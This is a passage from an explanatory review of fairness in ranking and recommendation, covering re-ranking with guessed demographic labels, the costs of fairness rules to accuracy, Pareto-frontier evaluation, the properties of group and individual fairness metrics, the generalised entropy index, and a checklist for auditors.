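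Many sites do not know their providers' gender or ethnicity, so they guess from names or photographs. If software mistakes candidate C for a woman and D for a man, DetGreedy produces the order A, C, B, E, D, F. Men and women alternate under the guessed labels, and the list meets every floor and ceiling, but in reality three men still come first and three women last.

Ghosh and his co-authors tested this on LinkedIn's slower algorithm, DetConstSort, with real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. They had self-reported gender for everyone, and they paid workers to judge each person's ethnicity from a photograph. They then replaced these labels with guesses that several programs made from names or faces.

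For the chess players, re-ranking with guessed labels produced much less fair lists than re-ranking with the original labels, and the guesses from one pair of programs made the lists less fair than no re-ranking. That pair labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, which pushed the actual Hispanic men below their original share. Among the founders, all five people the software labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. Results for the equestrians were better on average, but most programs misclassified Asian men as white, which left Asian men under-represented.

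NDCG stayed high whether or not the re-ranking worked, so it did not reveal these failures. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use guessed labels for fair re-ranking unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

#### Using the probabilities

A program that gives someone a 70% chance of being a man provides more information than the label "man". If ten people each have that chance, counting the most likely label gives ten men, although the expected number is seven. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, therefore limit the expected number of people from each group in every prefix:

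$$\sum_i\sum_{j\le k}P_{i\ell}R_{ij}\;\le\;U_{k\ell}\,(1+\text{slack}_k)$$

*P*ᵢℓ is the probability that person *i* belongs to group ℓ, *R*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that person is at place *j*, and *U*ₖℓ is the maximum number of people from group ℓ allowed in the first *k* places. When each group may take up to half the places, the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*. Provably, the best such list very probably stays close to the limits, and no method can guarantee a much smaller excess.

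The guarantee is weak for short lists because its slack also includes a large constant. For 25 places, two groups and a 5% chance of failure, it would allow one group more than 25 people. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi used a much smaller slack, which the proof does not cover.

Even so, Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method worked well. They scored lists from 0 (least balanced) to 1 (most balanced). On artificial data where guesses were less reliable for the minority, their method scored 0.81, against 0.75 with no fairness rule and at most 0.68 for strict rules that treated guesses as facts. On the chess data, it scored 0.67, against 0.61 for those strict rules, even though the estimated probabilities were poor. Only 31% of the people with more than a 75% estimated chance of being non-white men had that label.

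### Missing labels, mixed identities and privacy

A site that only wants to measure fairness can manage without a label for each person. It needs the group's share of the list, which it can estimate by correcting for the software's known error rates. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, build on a standard correction:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{share labelled as the group}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

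Suppose software labels 80% of women and 10% of men as women. If women make up 40% of the pool and 20% of the first page, the software labels 38% of the pool and 24% of the page as women. Women's share of the page then appears to be about two thirds of their share of the pool, when it is really half. Correcting for the software's error rates recovers the true shares of 40% and 20%.

The error rates must come from people similar to those in the search results, because software that works well across a whole site may work badly for nurses or engineers. Jaenich and colleagues run the same search on a separate set of people with known labels and calculate the error rates from the top results. In tests on the 2022 TREC data, this gave more accurate fairness estimates than earlier methods. The method still assumes that people who disclose their group resemble those who do not.

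No correction can fix a poor set of categories. Ghosh and his co-authors had only binary gender labels and four ethnic categories, and they dropped up to 6% of the people in a dataset because the workers could not agree on an ethnicity. People of mixed heritage may be among those most likely to be left out of a fairness score this way. Overlapping groups are better for them, as long as the site does not confuse belonging to several groups with uncertainty about which group someone belongs to. Someone who is both black and Asian belongs fully to both groups, which is different from having a 50% chance of belonging to each.

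The right group label also depends on the harm being studied. Airbnb uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to what they see. A company checking whether its workforce matches its applicants has more reason to ask people how they identify.

A site can still measure group shares when privacy limits what it can collect. In one method, each person's device reverses a yes-or-no answer with a known probability, so no single record reveals the person's true answer. If the device reverses 25% of answers and 40% of the records are marked "woman", correcting for the reversals gives an estimated share of 30%. The estimate is less precise because the correction doubles any random error in the recorded share.

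### Checks before trusting a fairness number

A site can test its inputs with a small experiment, a sample of labels and some recalculation:

- Swap the top result with a random lower one in a small share of searches, and compare the measured drop in clicks with the attention weights in use. On a grid, do this for rows and columns.
- Compare predicted with actual clicks. Hager and colleagues recommend checking whether the errors depend on where the old system placed items, since that suggests that the relevance scores still reflect past placement.
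- For each group, compare scores with a later outcome, such as an interview result. Include some low-ranked people, or the check will miss those whom the model underrates. If one group's scores all lie close together, calculate what share of its qualified people the top places are likely to contain.
- Recalculate exposure with flatter and steeper weights. If the verdict changes, publish the range.
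- Ask a random sample of people in real search results which groups they belong to. Use their answers to estimate the labelling errors, then recalculate the fairness score many times with labels drawn at random to match those errors. Report the spread of scores and the number of people with no label.

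## Measuring what fairness costs in accuracy

The cost of a fairness rule is the accuracy a site loses by following it. As a share of the score of the list it would otherwise show, the cost is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{U_{\text{sorted}}-U_{\text{fair}}}{U_{\text{sorted}}}$$

where *U* is DCG or another accuracy score. The same rule can be almost free for one set of items and expensive for another. In the list of six, equal exposure moves 0.69 units of exposure from the men to the women (with natural logarithms), whatever their relevance. The DCG lost is roughly that amount times the gap between the groups' average relevance. If the women's relevances are lower, the even mix of two lists is still the best solution, but it costs more:

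| Women's relevances | Gap in average relevance | DCG lost | Share of sorting's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 | 0.42 | 9% | 96% |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.79 | 21% | 98% |

The last column compares the loss with the gain from sorting over a random order. In the first row, a random order would lose 0.8%, so a loss of 0.4% is more than half of that gain. A small percentage loss in DCG is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports how much a random order would lose.

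### Varied tastes make fairness cheap

All employers in that example agree about the candidates. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, studied what happens when users disagree. In their model, the site shows each user one item, drawing item *j* for user *i* with probability ρᵢⱼ. If it shows that item, the user and the item both gain *w*ᵢⱼ. Each side's gain is then divided by the most the site could give it:

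$$U_i=\frac{\sum_j\rho_{ij}w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}},\qquad I_j=\frac{\sum_i\rho_{ij}w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

A user scores 1 if the site always shows their favourite, and an item scores 1 if the site shows it to everyone. Fairness to each side is the score of its worst-off member. If *I*\* is the highest value that the lowest item score can reach, the site solves

$$\max_\rho\;\min_i U_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_j I_j\ge\gamma I^*$$

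When γ = 0, there is no item rule and every user scores 1. The price of fairness is the drop in the lowest user score when γ rises from 0 to 1.

Take two research papers and readers who value their favourite at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half the readers prefer each paper, the site can show everyone their favourite, which is also the best it can do for the papers. If all readers prefer the same paper, the strictest rule makes the site show each paper half the time, and every reader's score falls to (0.45 + 0.05)/0.9 = 0.56. Between these extremes, the price depends on how many readers have the less common taste:

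| Readers who prefer the less popular paper | Price of fairness |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 0 |

Greenwood and her co-authors prove that the same pattern holds for any number of items when two groups of users have exactly opposite preferences. The loss from fairness falls steadily as the groups approach equal size. With more than two items, the loss may not reach zero, because the site still has to show someone the items that neither group likes best.

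When users' tastes vary, fairness to items reduces accuracy little, because an item that most people dislike can be recommended to the few who love it with no loss of accuracy. The paper also proves that, with *K* types of user, some optimal solution shows at most *K* − 1 items to more than one type, so it meets the fairness rule mainly by matching each item to one type of user. Greenwood and colleagues therefore recommend applying an item fairness rule to all users together, not separately within groups of similar users, whose tastes vary less.

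#### Users the site does not know

A second theorem concerns new users. A site that knows nothing about a user's taste might assume it is the average of everyone else's, which makes the user appear to have no strong preferences. An item rule then gives the site a reason to show that user the items that nobody else wants.

For example, theory readers value a theory paper at 1, a general survey at 0.1 and an applied paper at 0.05. Applied readers value the survey the same but the other two the opposite way round. The site knows the tastes of 80% of its readers, half of each type. The other 20% are new and split the same way, but the site estimates that each of them values the three papers at 0.525, 0.1 and 0.525. The worst-off reader's true score is then:

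| | All tastes known | 20% of readers new |
|---|---|---|
| No item rule | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Strictest item rule | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The figure of 0.53 assumes that the site shows new readers theory and applied papers equally often. Under the strictest rule, the site has to show the survey to someone, and new readers seem to mind it least, so they see only the survey. In general, not knowing users' tastes need not reduce the worst-off user's score by more than half when there is no item rule, but it can remove almost all of that score when there is one. Maximising the lowest user score does not prevent this, because the site calculates that score from the same wrong estimates.

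Fairness can reduce accuracy more for users with weak preferences, even when the site estimates those preferences correctly. Greenwood and her co-authors cite earlier work pointing out that this gives users a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are.

#### The test on research papers

To test the theory, the researchers built a recommender for computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. They estimated an author's interest in a new paper from how similar its text was to that of the closest paper the author had posted before 2020. These estimates helped predict which papers authors later cited. With no item rule, on average more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to anyone.

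They drew samples of 200 papers and 500 authors and solved the problem for 50 values of γ. The loss to the worst-off author stayed fairly small until item fairness reached about 90% of its maximum, then rose steeply. This is probably because many placements of the papers are still possible just below the maximum, while at the maximum the placement must be whatever suits the worst-off paper. A site that stops at 90% would avoid most of the loss. The loss was larger in samples of authors with similar interests, as the first theorem predicts.

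The experiment did not reproduce the worst case that the second theorem describes. When the researchers hid the histories of 10% of authors, those authors got poor recommendations even without an item rule, and adding the rule barely changed those recommendations.

The curve is good evidence about the shape of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy but weaker evidence about its size, because textual similarity only approximates what a reader gains and the model recommends one paper instead of a list. The curve also tracks the worst-off author, whose proportional loss is at least as large as the average author's.

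### Computing the frontier for a dataset

A loss of accuracy may come from the fairness rule itself or from a wasteful way of meeting it. Telling these apart requires the Pareto frontier, which can't be found by checking every possible set of lists. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 for just one user.

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, approximate the frontier from the hidden part of users' histories:

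1. Give every user the items in their hidden history, up to *k* of them, choosing the least shown ones if there are too many. Fill any empty places with rarely shown items.
2. Replace the item that appears in the most lists with one that appears in none or, failing that, with the least shown item. Change the lists where this does least harm first.
3. Record accuracy and fairness after each replacement, and stop when no item appears more often than an equal split requires, rounded up.

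In the Last.fm data, 1,836 users each have ten places to fill from 2,823 artists, an average of about 6.5 places per artist, so the process stops when no artist appears more than seven times.

The recorded scores trace the frontier. A system's score is its distance from a chosen point on it, usually the point halfway along its length. With *r* for accuracy, *f* for fairness and asterisks for the chosen point, this is

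$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{(r-r^*)^2+(f-f^*)^2}$$

and a lower distance is better. A site that cares more about accuracy can choose a point nearer the accurate end.

#### Results on Last.fm

*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works, using four recommenders and three re-ranking methods on six datasets. The table shows results for the most accurate recommender on Last.fm. Jain's index measures how evenly artists appear across all the lists. It is 1 if all artists appear equally often, and about 0.08 if 8% of them share all the places equally. Entropy, in the last column, is a less strict measure of evenness.

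| Re-ranking | NDCG | Jain's index | Distance, using Jain | Distance, using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.261 | 0.082 | 0.949 | 0.706 |
| Greedy substitution | 0.252 | 0.095 | 0.947 | 0.700 |
| Borda count | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.932 | 0.746 |
| COMBMNZ | 0.115 | 0.215 | 0.978 | 0.797 |

Greedy substitution swaps popular items for rarer ones where the predicted loss is smallest, and it reduced NDCG by 3%. The other two methods, Borda count and COMBMNZ, merge the original order with one that favours rarely shown items. They reached almost the same Jain's index, but Borda count reduced NDCG by 35% and COMBMNZ by 56%, so COMBMNZ's extra loss brought little or no gain in fairness by that index. Whether Borda count improved on the original list depends on the fairness measure. Its distance is the lowest of the four when fairness is measured by Jain's index, but higher than the original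 list's when it is measured by entropy.

The distances differ little because most of each one comes from the difficulty of predicting what people will like, not from accuracy lost to fairness. The frontier is built from the hidden histories, so its most accurate point has an NDCG of 1, while the best real recommender reached 0.261. A frontier built from the model's own predictions would better isolate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the model's errors would carry over into it.

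#### How robust the method is

The researchers compared their calculated frontier with the true one on 100 tiny samples per dataset, each with two to five users and at most five items. At least 93% matched exactly on every dataset, and the largest error in any sample was 0.122. These results are reassuring, but samples this small give little evidence of how errors build up across thousands of users. Calculating only six points on each frontier gave nearly the same ranking of systems as calculating every point. On Last.fm, this reduced the computing time from 19 minutes to two.

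Rampisela and colleagues conclude that averaging accuracy and fairness, though simpler than using the distance, is unreliable because the average gives more weight to whichever score varies more. The two methods led to different best systems in 29% of comparisons between real recommenders, and in 74% of those using artificial lists with accuracy ranging from zero to the maximum.

Another of their results weakens that conclusion. When they measured distance by adding the two gaps instead of squaring them, they got the same ranking as with the average. The method's advantage over an average at the midpoint therefore depends on the squaring, which penalises one large gap more than two moderate ones. That preference is reasonable, but the data do not require it. The frontier is more useful for showing what is possible, such as how even exposure could be while NDCG stays above 0.8.

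### Reading the trade-off as a tax

When a government taxes a product, the seller usually passes part of the tax on to buyers. The share they pass on depends on elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Buyers bear most of a tax on bread because they keep buying it when its price rises, while sellers bear more of a tax on diamonds because buyers can easily do without them.

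Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, apply this idea to rankings. A fairness rule taxes well-exposed groups of items to subsidise the others, and users pay part of the tax in lost accuracy. Many fairness measures then become special cases of one formula with a setting *t*. If a rich group has total benefit *v*ᵣ and a poor group has *v*ₚ, the next item from the poor group counts

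$$\left(\frac{v_r}{v_p}\right)^{|t|}$$

times as much. With totals of 3 and 1, that is three times as much when *t* is 1 and nine times when *t* is 2. Plotting fairness for many values of *t* gives a curve, and the area under it, called EF, is an overall score.

Re-ranking methods that lose about the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much fairness they deliver, and what kind. The researchers compared methods at about 99% of the original NDCG, a loss of about 1% that they consider acceptable to a platform. On data from the games store Steam, with lists of ten, CPFair kept 99.1% of NDCG and had an EF of −1.57 (higher is fairer), while P-MMF kept 98.9% and had an EF of −0.92. Their own method, ElasticRank, kept 99.5% and had an EF of −0.83, though they designed it for this score. The curves showed that P-MMF helped the poorest groups but did little to restrain the richest, while CPFair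 did the opposite.

The economic theory is less convincing than the comparison. Xu and colleagues advise taking exposure from groups with high elasticity to limit users' losses, but in their formula the share of the tax passed on to users rises with elasticity. Their elasticity also depends only on the groups' totals and the chosen *t*. In economics, elasticity depends on what else buyers could choose, which here would mean how much users like the alternatives. Users' liking for the alternatives kept the loss from fairness small in Greenwood's model and in the list of six.

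A more direct measure is elasticity, the percentage of accuracy lost for each 1% gain in fairness. On Last.fm, it was about 0.2% for both greedy substitution and Borda count when fairness was measured with Jain's index. When fairness was measured with entropy, it was 0.7% for greedy substitution and 1.8% for Borda count. Elasticities are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same fairness measure.

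### Why live tests often find no loss

Most of the live tests at LinkedIn and Google found no significant loss, in contrast to results such as the 35% loss on Last.fm. The systems and rules differed, so the comparison is loose, but there are three reasons why the same change could appear to reduce accuracy offline but not in live use.

**Uncertain relevance.** Sorting by predicted relevance tends to put items whose scores are too high by chance near the top, which exaggerates the predicted loss from moving them down. Suppose two candidates both have a true relevance of 0.5, and the model scores each at either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The higher score averages 0.55, so choosing at random instead of by score appears to lose 9% of the relevance, although the true loss is zero. Models that move uncertain scores towards the average make this error less often.

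Many live tests are too small to detect the expected loss. If 5% of searches lead to a message, a test needs about 3 million searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative drop, and about 19 million to have the same chance of detecting a 0.4% drop. Reports of "no significant loss" should therefore include the range of losses that the test could not rule out.

A test lasting a few weeks may end before users tire of worse lists and leave. It may also miss benefits, since small providers who get more exposure may stay on the site, and the system learns who likes their items. The long-term loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the test result.

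### When there is no trade-off

A fairness rule removes some possible lists and adds none, so it cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. Some researchers argue that fairness need not reduce accuracy. If a site already shows the most accurate lists possible, this can be true only if accuracy stays the same. When a study reports that accuracy rose, the original lists were not the best possible by the measure it used.

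Real lists are often far from the best possible, so such gains occur. In the 2026 study, Borda count raised NDCG in three of 24 cases, each time for the least accurate of the four recommenders on that dataset. On QK-video, a dataset of video-sharing records, it raised one recommender's NDCG from 0.009 to 0.011 and its Jain's index from 0.483 to 0.815. But the most accurate recommender on the same data had an NDCG of 0.038 before re-ranking and 0.025 afterwards. Re-ranking improved a poor model on both measures, but a better model would have helped users far more. This result therefore supports the claim less strongly than cases where the unfairness came from a modelling error, which Zehlike and Castillo argue can happen.

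The result also depends on how the study measures accuracy. On QK-video and the Jester set of rated jokes, the frontier came close to perfect fairness and perfect NDCG together. The typical QK-video user had only two videos in their hidden history, so the other eight places could go to rarely shown videos without lowering NDCG, though real users might well notice eight arbitrary videos. Reaching that frontier would also require the site to know which two videos each person wants. The best real recommender lost a third of its NDCG on these data.

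A biased measure can also exaggerate the loss of accuracy from making rankings fairer. Offline tests usually count an item as irrelevant if the user never clicked it, even if the old system never showed it to them. Fairer lists contain more of these unshown items, so the tests overstate the loss. The problem is worse in studies that treat the model's own scores as the truth, as Xu and colleagues do, because the original list then scores exactly 1 and no re-ranking can improve on it.

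Prejudice in the data has a similar effect. Singh and Joachims say the men's lead in the list of six might come only from biased employers. If it does, and the women's true values are also 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, sorting by recorded score puts the best woman below the weakest man. The even mix then raises true DCG by 0.1%, although the recorded scores show a loss of 0.4%. Only later results, such as job performance, can show which figure is right.

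## Checking what a fairness score really measures

A fairness score can mislead even when its inputs are accurate. Suppose a site ranks one man and one woman and tosses a coin to decide who comes first. When the woman is first, her exposure is 1.585 times the man's, and when she is second, it is 0.631 times his. The average ratio is 1.11, which wrongly suggests that the site favours her by 11%. Dividing his exposure by hers also gives an average of 1.11, so the site appears to favour each of them over the other. The difference between their exposures averages zero, which is correct because each is equally likely to come first.

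*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of two to prove that the ratio has this fault. Longer lists have it too. When the six job candidates are in random order, the average ratio is 1.07, whichever gender is on top of the fraction. An auditor can avoid the problem by averaging each group's exposure over all the lists before dividing.

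### Properties that group measures fail

Schumacher and colleagues checked 11 measures of group fairness against 13 properties, eight of which are shown in the table. The prefix measures are Yang and Stoyanovich's rND, rKL and a third version based on ratios. Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) compares each group's share of exposure with its share of the population. Pairwise parity looks at all pairs with one person from each group. It is the share of pairs in which the protected person ranks higher minus the share in which the unprotected person does.

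| Property | Prefix measures | AWRF | Exposure difference | Exposure ratio | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is worse off | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stays within fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always rises when a protected person swaps places with a higher-placed, no more relevant rival | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives more weight to swaps near the top | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
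| Averages its ideal value over random orders | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the same extreme scores for any list length | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has the same extreme scores for any group sizes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penalises the worst case for each group equally | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The difference in average exposure between groups depends on list length as well as ranking order. If all the men rank above all the women, the women's average exposure minus the men's is −0.32 with three people in each group but only −0.04 with 300 in each, because logarithmic weights are nearly flat far down a long list. Pairwise parity is −1 in both cases. An exposure difference of −0.04 could therefore mean a small imbalance in a short list or complete separation in a long one.

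Fairness scores can also mislead when a minority is small. In a list of 100 people with two women, AWRF is above 0.999 when the women are in the last two places and about 0.99 when they are in the first two, on a scale where 1 is perfectly fair. The measure therefore penalises putting them first more than putting them last. Schumacher and colleagues warn that such scores can hide discrimination against a minority, in line with what Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner had found in *Measuring Group Advantage*.

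Another problem with measures that divide exposure by relevance is that adding the same number to everyone's relevance changes the result. In the earlier sorted list, with the women's relevances at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the women get 14% more exposure per unit of relevance than the men. After adding 1 to all six scores, they get 28% less. Switching from a rating scale of 0 to 4 to one of 1 to 5 also adds 1 to every score. In the researchers' test on Wikipedia articles from the 2021 TREC track, this kind of change reversed the result for two of the five queries shown.

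Some of the "No" entries in the table are not faults. AWRF and the prefix measures count any departure from the target as unfair, so moving a woman up a list that already favours women makes the score worse, as their designers intended. The average of such a measure over random orders also cannot equal its ideal value, because some random orders are lopsided. Schumacher and colleagues accept that a measure need not have every property. They recommend pairwise parity for ranking a whole population if the top places need no extra weight, but it does not apply when a system ranks only a selection, where the exposure measures are more suitable.

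### Different measures on the same data

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) compared fairness measures on four book recommenders, with women authors as the protected group, and on the systems that teams had entered in three TREC tasks. The measures often put the systems in different orders from fairest to least fair, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was AWRF, with an equal-exposure target, and Diaz and colleagues' distance from expected exposure.

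In the published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), the most consistent pair was instead AWRF and a score based on FA\*IR's coin test. Since the most consistent pair changed between versions, it would be unwise to treat the scores in either pair as interchangeable. The book data are also limited evidence of disagreement, because four recommenders give only six pairs of recommenders to compare, and one close result can change the correlation a lot.

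Many books had no recorded author gender, and the prefix measures give a perfect fairness score to any list with fewer than ten labelled items, so Raj and Ekstrand dropped those measures from the comparison. They also replaced the exposure ratio with a smoothed logarithm of it, because the ratio approaches infinity as the unprotected group's exposure falls towards zero. In their sensitivity tests, changing the assumed chance that a user stops after each item affected almost all the measures. Changing the length of the list affected the ratio measures and the coin-test score, except on the TREC data.

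They recommend AWRF for single lists because it works with more than two groups and with people who belong partly to several, although it has only one of Schumacher and colleagues' properties. That justifies calculating AWRF but not reporting it alone, because it does not show which groups are losing exposure. Also reporting each group's exposure minus its target would show this. For equal exposure over many lists, they recommend Diaz and colleagues' disparity term. When exposure should follow relevance, they recommend the full distance along with its relevance term, or Biega and colleagues' measure if few items have relevance labels.

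### Scores for individual items and users

Rampisela's thesis examines measures that compare individual items or users instead of groups. One recurring fault is that no set of lists can reach the best or worst value on the scale. Jain's index, for example, cannot exceed 0.5 when five users each see ten of 100 items, because at most 50 items can appear. It also cannot fall below 0.1, because a list cannot show the same item twice, so at least ten items must appear. With 15 users, the 150 places cannot be divided evenly among the 100 items, so the highest possible value is 0.9.

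Rampisela's repair is to work out the fairest and least fair lists that are possible, then rescale the measure so that they score the two ends of the range:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

With five users, a Jain's index of 0.3 rescales to 0.5, so a result that looked poor is halfway between the least fair and the fairest lists the system could have shown.

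Some fairness measures are undefined in certain cases. The usual formula for entropy, for instance, takes the logarithm of each item's share of exposure, which is undefined when that share is zero. Rampisela redefines such formulas to cover these cases. Without an agreed definition, two teams can handle an item with no exposure differently and publish different scores for the same lists.

Other faults concern what a measure leaves out:

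- One measure checks only whether an item appears, so an item that one user sees counts as much as an item that everybody sees.
- Another can give the fairest score whatever the lists contain, and Rampisela found no way to repair it.
- A measure that takes relevance into account ignores the cut-off *K*. It gives a site the same score whether it shows five items or 50, even though 45 items lose all their exposure in the shorter list.
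- In several measures of this type, relevant items outside the top *K* affect the score, so it does not depend only on what users see.

The study of measures that take relevance into account appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to Rampisela's list of publications.

Some measures of fairness for individual users compare how good each user's list is but ignore whether the users are alike. Others compare the lists of similar users but ignore whether the items are any good, so two people with the same tastes who get the same useless list count as fairly treated. Rampisela's measure, pairwise user unfairness, accounts for both how similar two users are and how much their lists differ in quality.

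### How group and individual scores relate

If a study measures fairness between groups with one formula and fairness between individuals with another, the two results may differ because of the formulas. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela et al., 2025), a paper in Rampisela's thesis, therefore collects measures that work for both and applies them to the quality of users' lists.

The generalised entropy index, which comes from research on income inequality, shows how the two levels fit together. Li and colleagues use it in their study of provider exposure. With *M* providers, let *e*ⱼ be the exposure of provider *j*, ē the average exposure, and *x*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ/ē the provider's exposure as a multiple of that average. The index is

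$$\text{GEI}(\alpha)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_j\bigl(x_j^{\alpha}\bigr)-1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\qquad(\alpha\ne 0,1)$$

It is zero when every provider has the same exposure. At the two excluded values, the formula becomes

$$\text{GEI}(1)=\operatorname{mean}_j\bigl(x_j\ln x_j\bigr),\qquad \text{GEI}(0)=-\operatorname{mean}_j\bigl(\ln x_j\bigr)$$

The index divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. To get the between-group part, replace each provider's exposure with its group's average and apply the same formula. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index. If group *c* has *M*_c providers with average exposure ē_c, then

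$$\text{GEI}_{\text{within}}(\alpha)=\sum_c\frac{M_c}{M}\left(\frac{\bar e_c}{\bar e}\right)^{\alpha}\text{GEI}_c(\alpha)$$

Suppose four providers have exposures of 6, 6, 2 and 2. Their average is 4, and the index at α = 2 is 0.125 however they are grouped. The split depends on who belongs with whom:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
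| 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

A test that compares only group averages misses the inequality in the first row, where two providers get three times as much exposure as the other two. Neither part of the index can be negative, so a total of zero also rules out any inequality between groups. The same split works for users if list quality replaces exposure in the formula.

Li and colleagues split the inequality in real recommendations into within-group and between-group parts. When they grouped providers by catalogue size, the within-group part was larger in most settings, especially for games on Steam and beers on the review site BeerAdvocate. Comparing small publishers with large ones would therefore have missed most of the inequality. When they grouped providers by how often users had interacted with each of their items, the between-group part was often much larger, particularly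 on Steam. The split does not identify the cause of the inequality, so a large between-group part does not prove that the recommender treats a group worse because of its catalogue or past popularity.

### When the fairer system depends on the measure

The setting α determines which inequalities count most. Low values emphasise providers with very little exposure, and high values emphasise those with a great deal. Take two systems that each divide 16 units of exposure among four providers:

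| System | Exposures | GEI(0) | GEI(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 0.179 | 0.094 |
| Y | 8, 3, 3, 2 | 0.144 | 0.172 |

Y is fairer at α = 0 because its least-exposed provider gets twice as much exposure as X's, but X is fairer at α = 2 because no provider dominates. Each α has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column. Choosing a familiar measure often means choosing an α. For a fixed number of providers, Jain's index ranks systems in the same order as GEI(2), and entropy in the same order as GEI(1).

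Li and colleagues tested eight fairness methods with two recommenders on three datasets, setting each method to keep about 90% of the original NDCG. On the beer data, with a recommender that predicts each user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, FairRec was the fairest method at α = 0 and 0.5, and ElasticRank was the fairest at α = 1 and 2. Lower scores are fairer. At α = 0, FairRec scored 0.893 and ElasticRank scored 1.222, while at α = 2, FairRec scored 1.952 and ElasticRank scored 1.561. The Gini index favoured FairRec and entropy favoured ElasticRank. A brewery that hardly anyone sees has reason to prefer FairRec, while a platform worried about a few dominant breweries has reason to prefer ElasticRank.

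A method can also improve on common measures while making things worse at the bottom. On Amazon's video games data, the training method FOCF lowered the Gini index from 0.918 to 0.894 but raised the generalised entropy index at α = 0, GEI(0), from 9.47 to 13.22. Some results did not depend on α, however, and with one recommender on Steam, CPFair was the fairest method at all four values of α.

#### Providers with no exposure

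GEI(0) has no finite value if any provider has no exposure at all, so Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. The size of that constant can decide which method looks fairer. In one run on Steam, FOCF gave every provider some exposure and P-MMF left two with none:

| Constant, as a share of average exposure | FOCF | P-MMF |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 1.77 | 1.96 |
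| One billionth | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| One millionth | 1.77 | 1.30 |

No provider's exposure differs meaningfully between the rows, yet the verdict changes. The number of providers with no exposure is easier to interpret than any of these scores, and an auditor should report it first.

The study may also miss the providers who most need attention. Before calculating exposure, Li and colleagues merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one. In the beer data, this combined 614 breweries, nearly half the total, so the scores cannot measure inequality among them. They acknowledge that merging providers may change which method looks fairest.

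### A checklist for an auditor

1. Work out the best and worst scores that any lists could get with the same numbers of users, items and places, and report them beside the actual score. Check what the formula does when a group has no relevant items or no exposure. If the measure uses relevance, keep the original rating scale or justify any change to it.

2. Repeat the calculation for several values of *K*, including the number of items that fit on the first screen. In DetGreedy's alternating list, the women's average exposure as a share of the men's changes with every extra place, from 63% for the first two places to 42%, 71%, 56% and finally 75% for all six. An auditor who publishes only one cut-off can make the list look much better or worse.

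3. Choose several measures before seeing the results, and link each one to a possible harm. For providers, a useful set is the number with no exposure, each group's exposure minus its target, and the generalised entropy index at a low and a high α. If the measures favour different systems, report the disagreement and explain which harm matters more in this setting. Averaging the scores would hide it.

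4. Find the stage at which items drop out. Count each group in the catalogue, among the retrieved candidates, after any business rules, and in the final list. Suppose small sellers supply 40% of a catalogue, 20% of the retrieved candidates and 20% of the places shown. A test that compares the final list with the candidates finds no problem, because the loss happened during retrieval.

5. Estimate the statistical error. If a group's share of exposure averages 20% over 100 searches and varies between searches with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% range is about 17% to 23%. For groups with few searches or few members, the range may be too wide to support any verdict. To estimate the error for more complicated scores, draw many random samples of whole searches or users and recalculate each time. Sampling single places would be wrong, because an item can rise in a list only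 if another falls. When comparing two systems, use the same searches for both and examine the differences search by search.

Retraining adds a separate source of error. Li and colleagues trained each method five times on Steam and examined 12 pairs of methods whose average scores changed order between α = 0 and α = 2. Seven of these reversals appeared in all five runs and four appeared in four runs, but the reversal between FairDual and FairRec appeared in only one.
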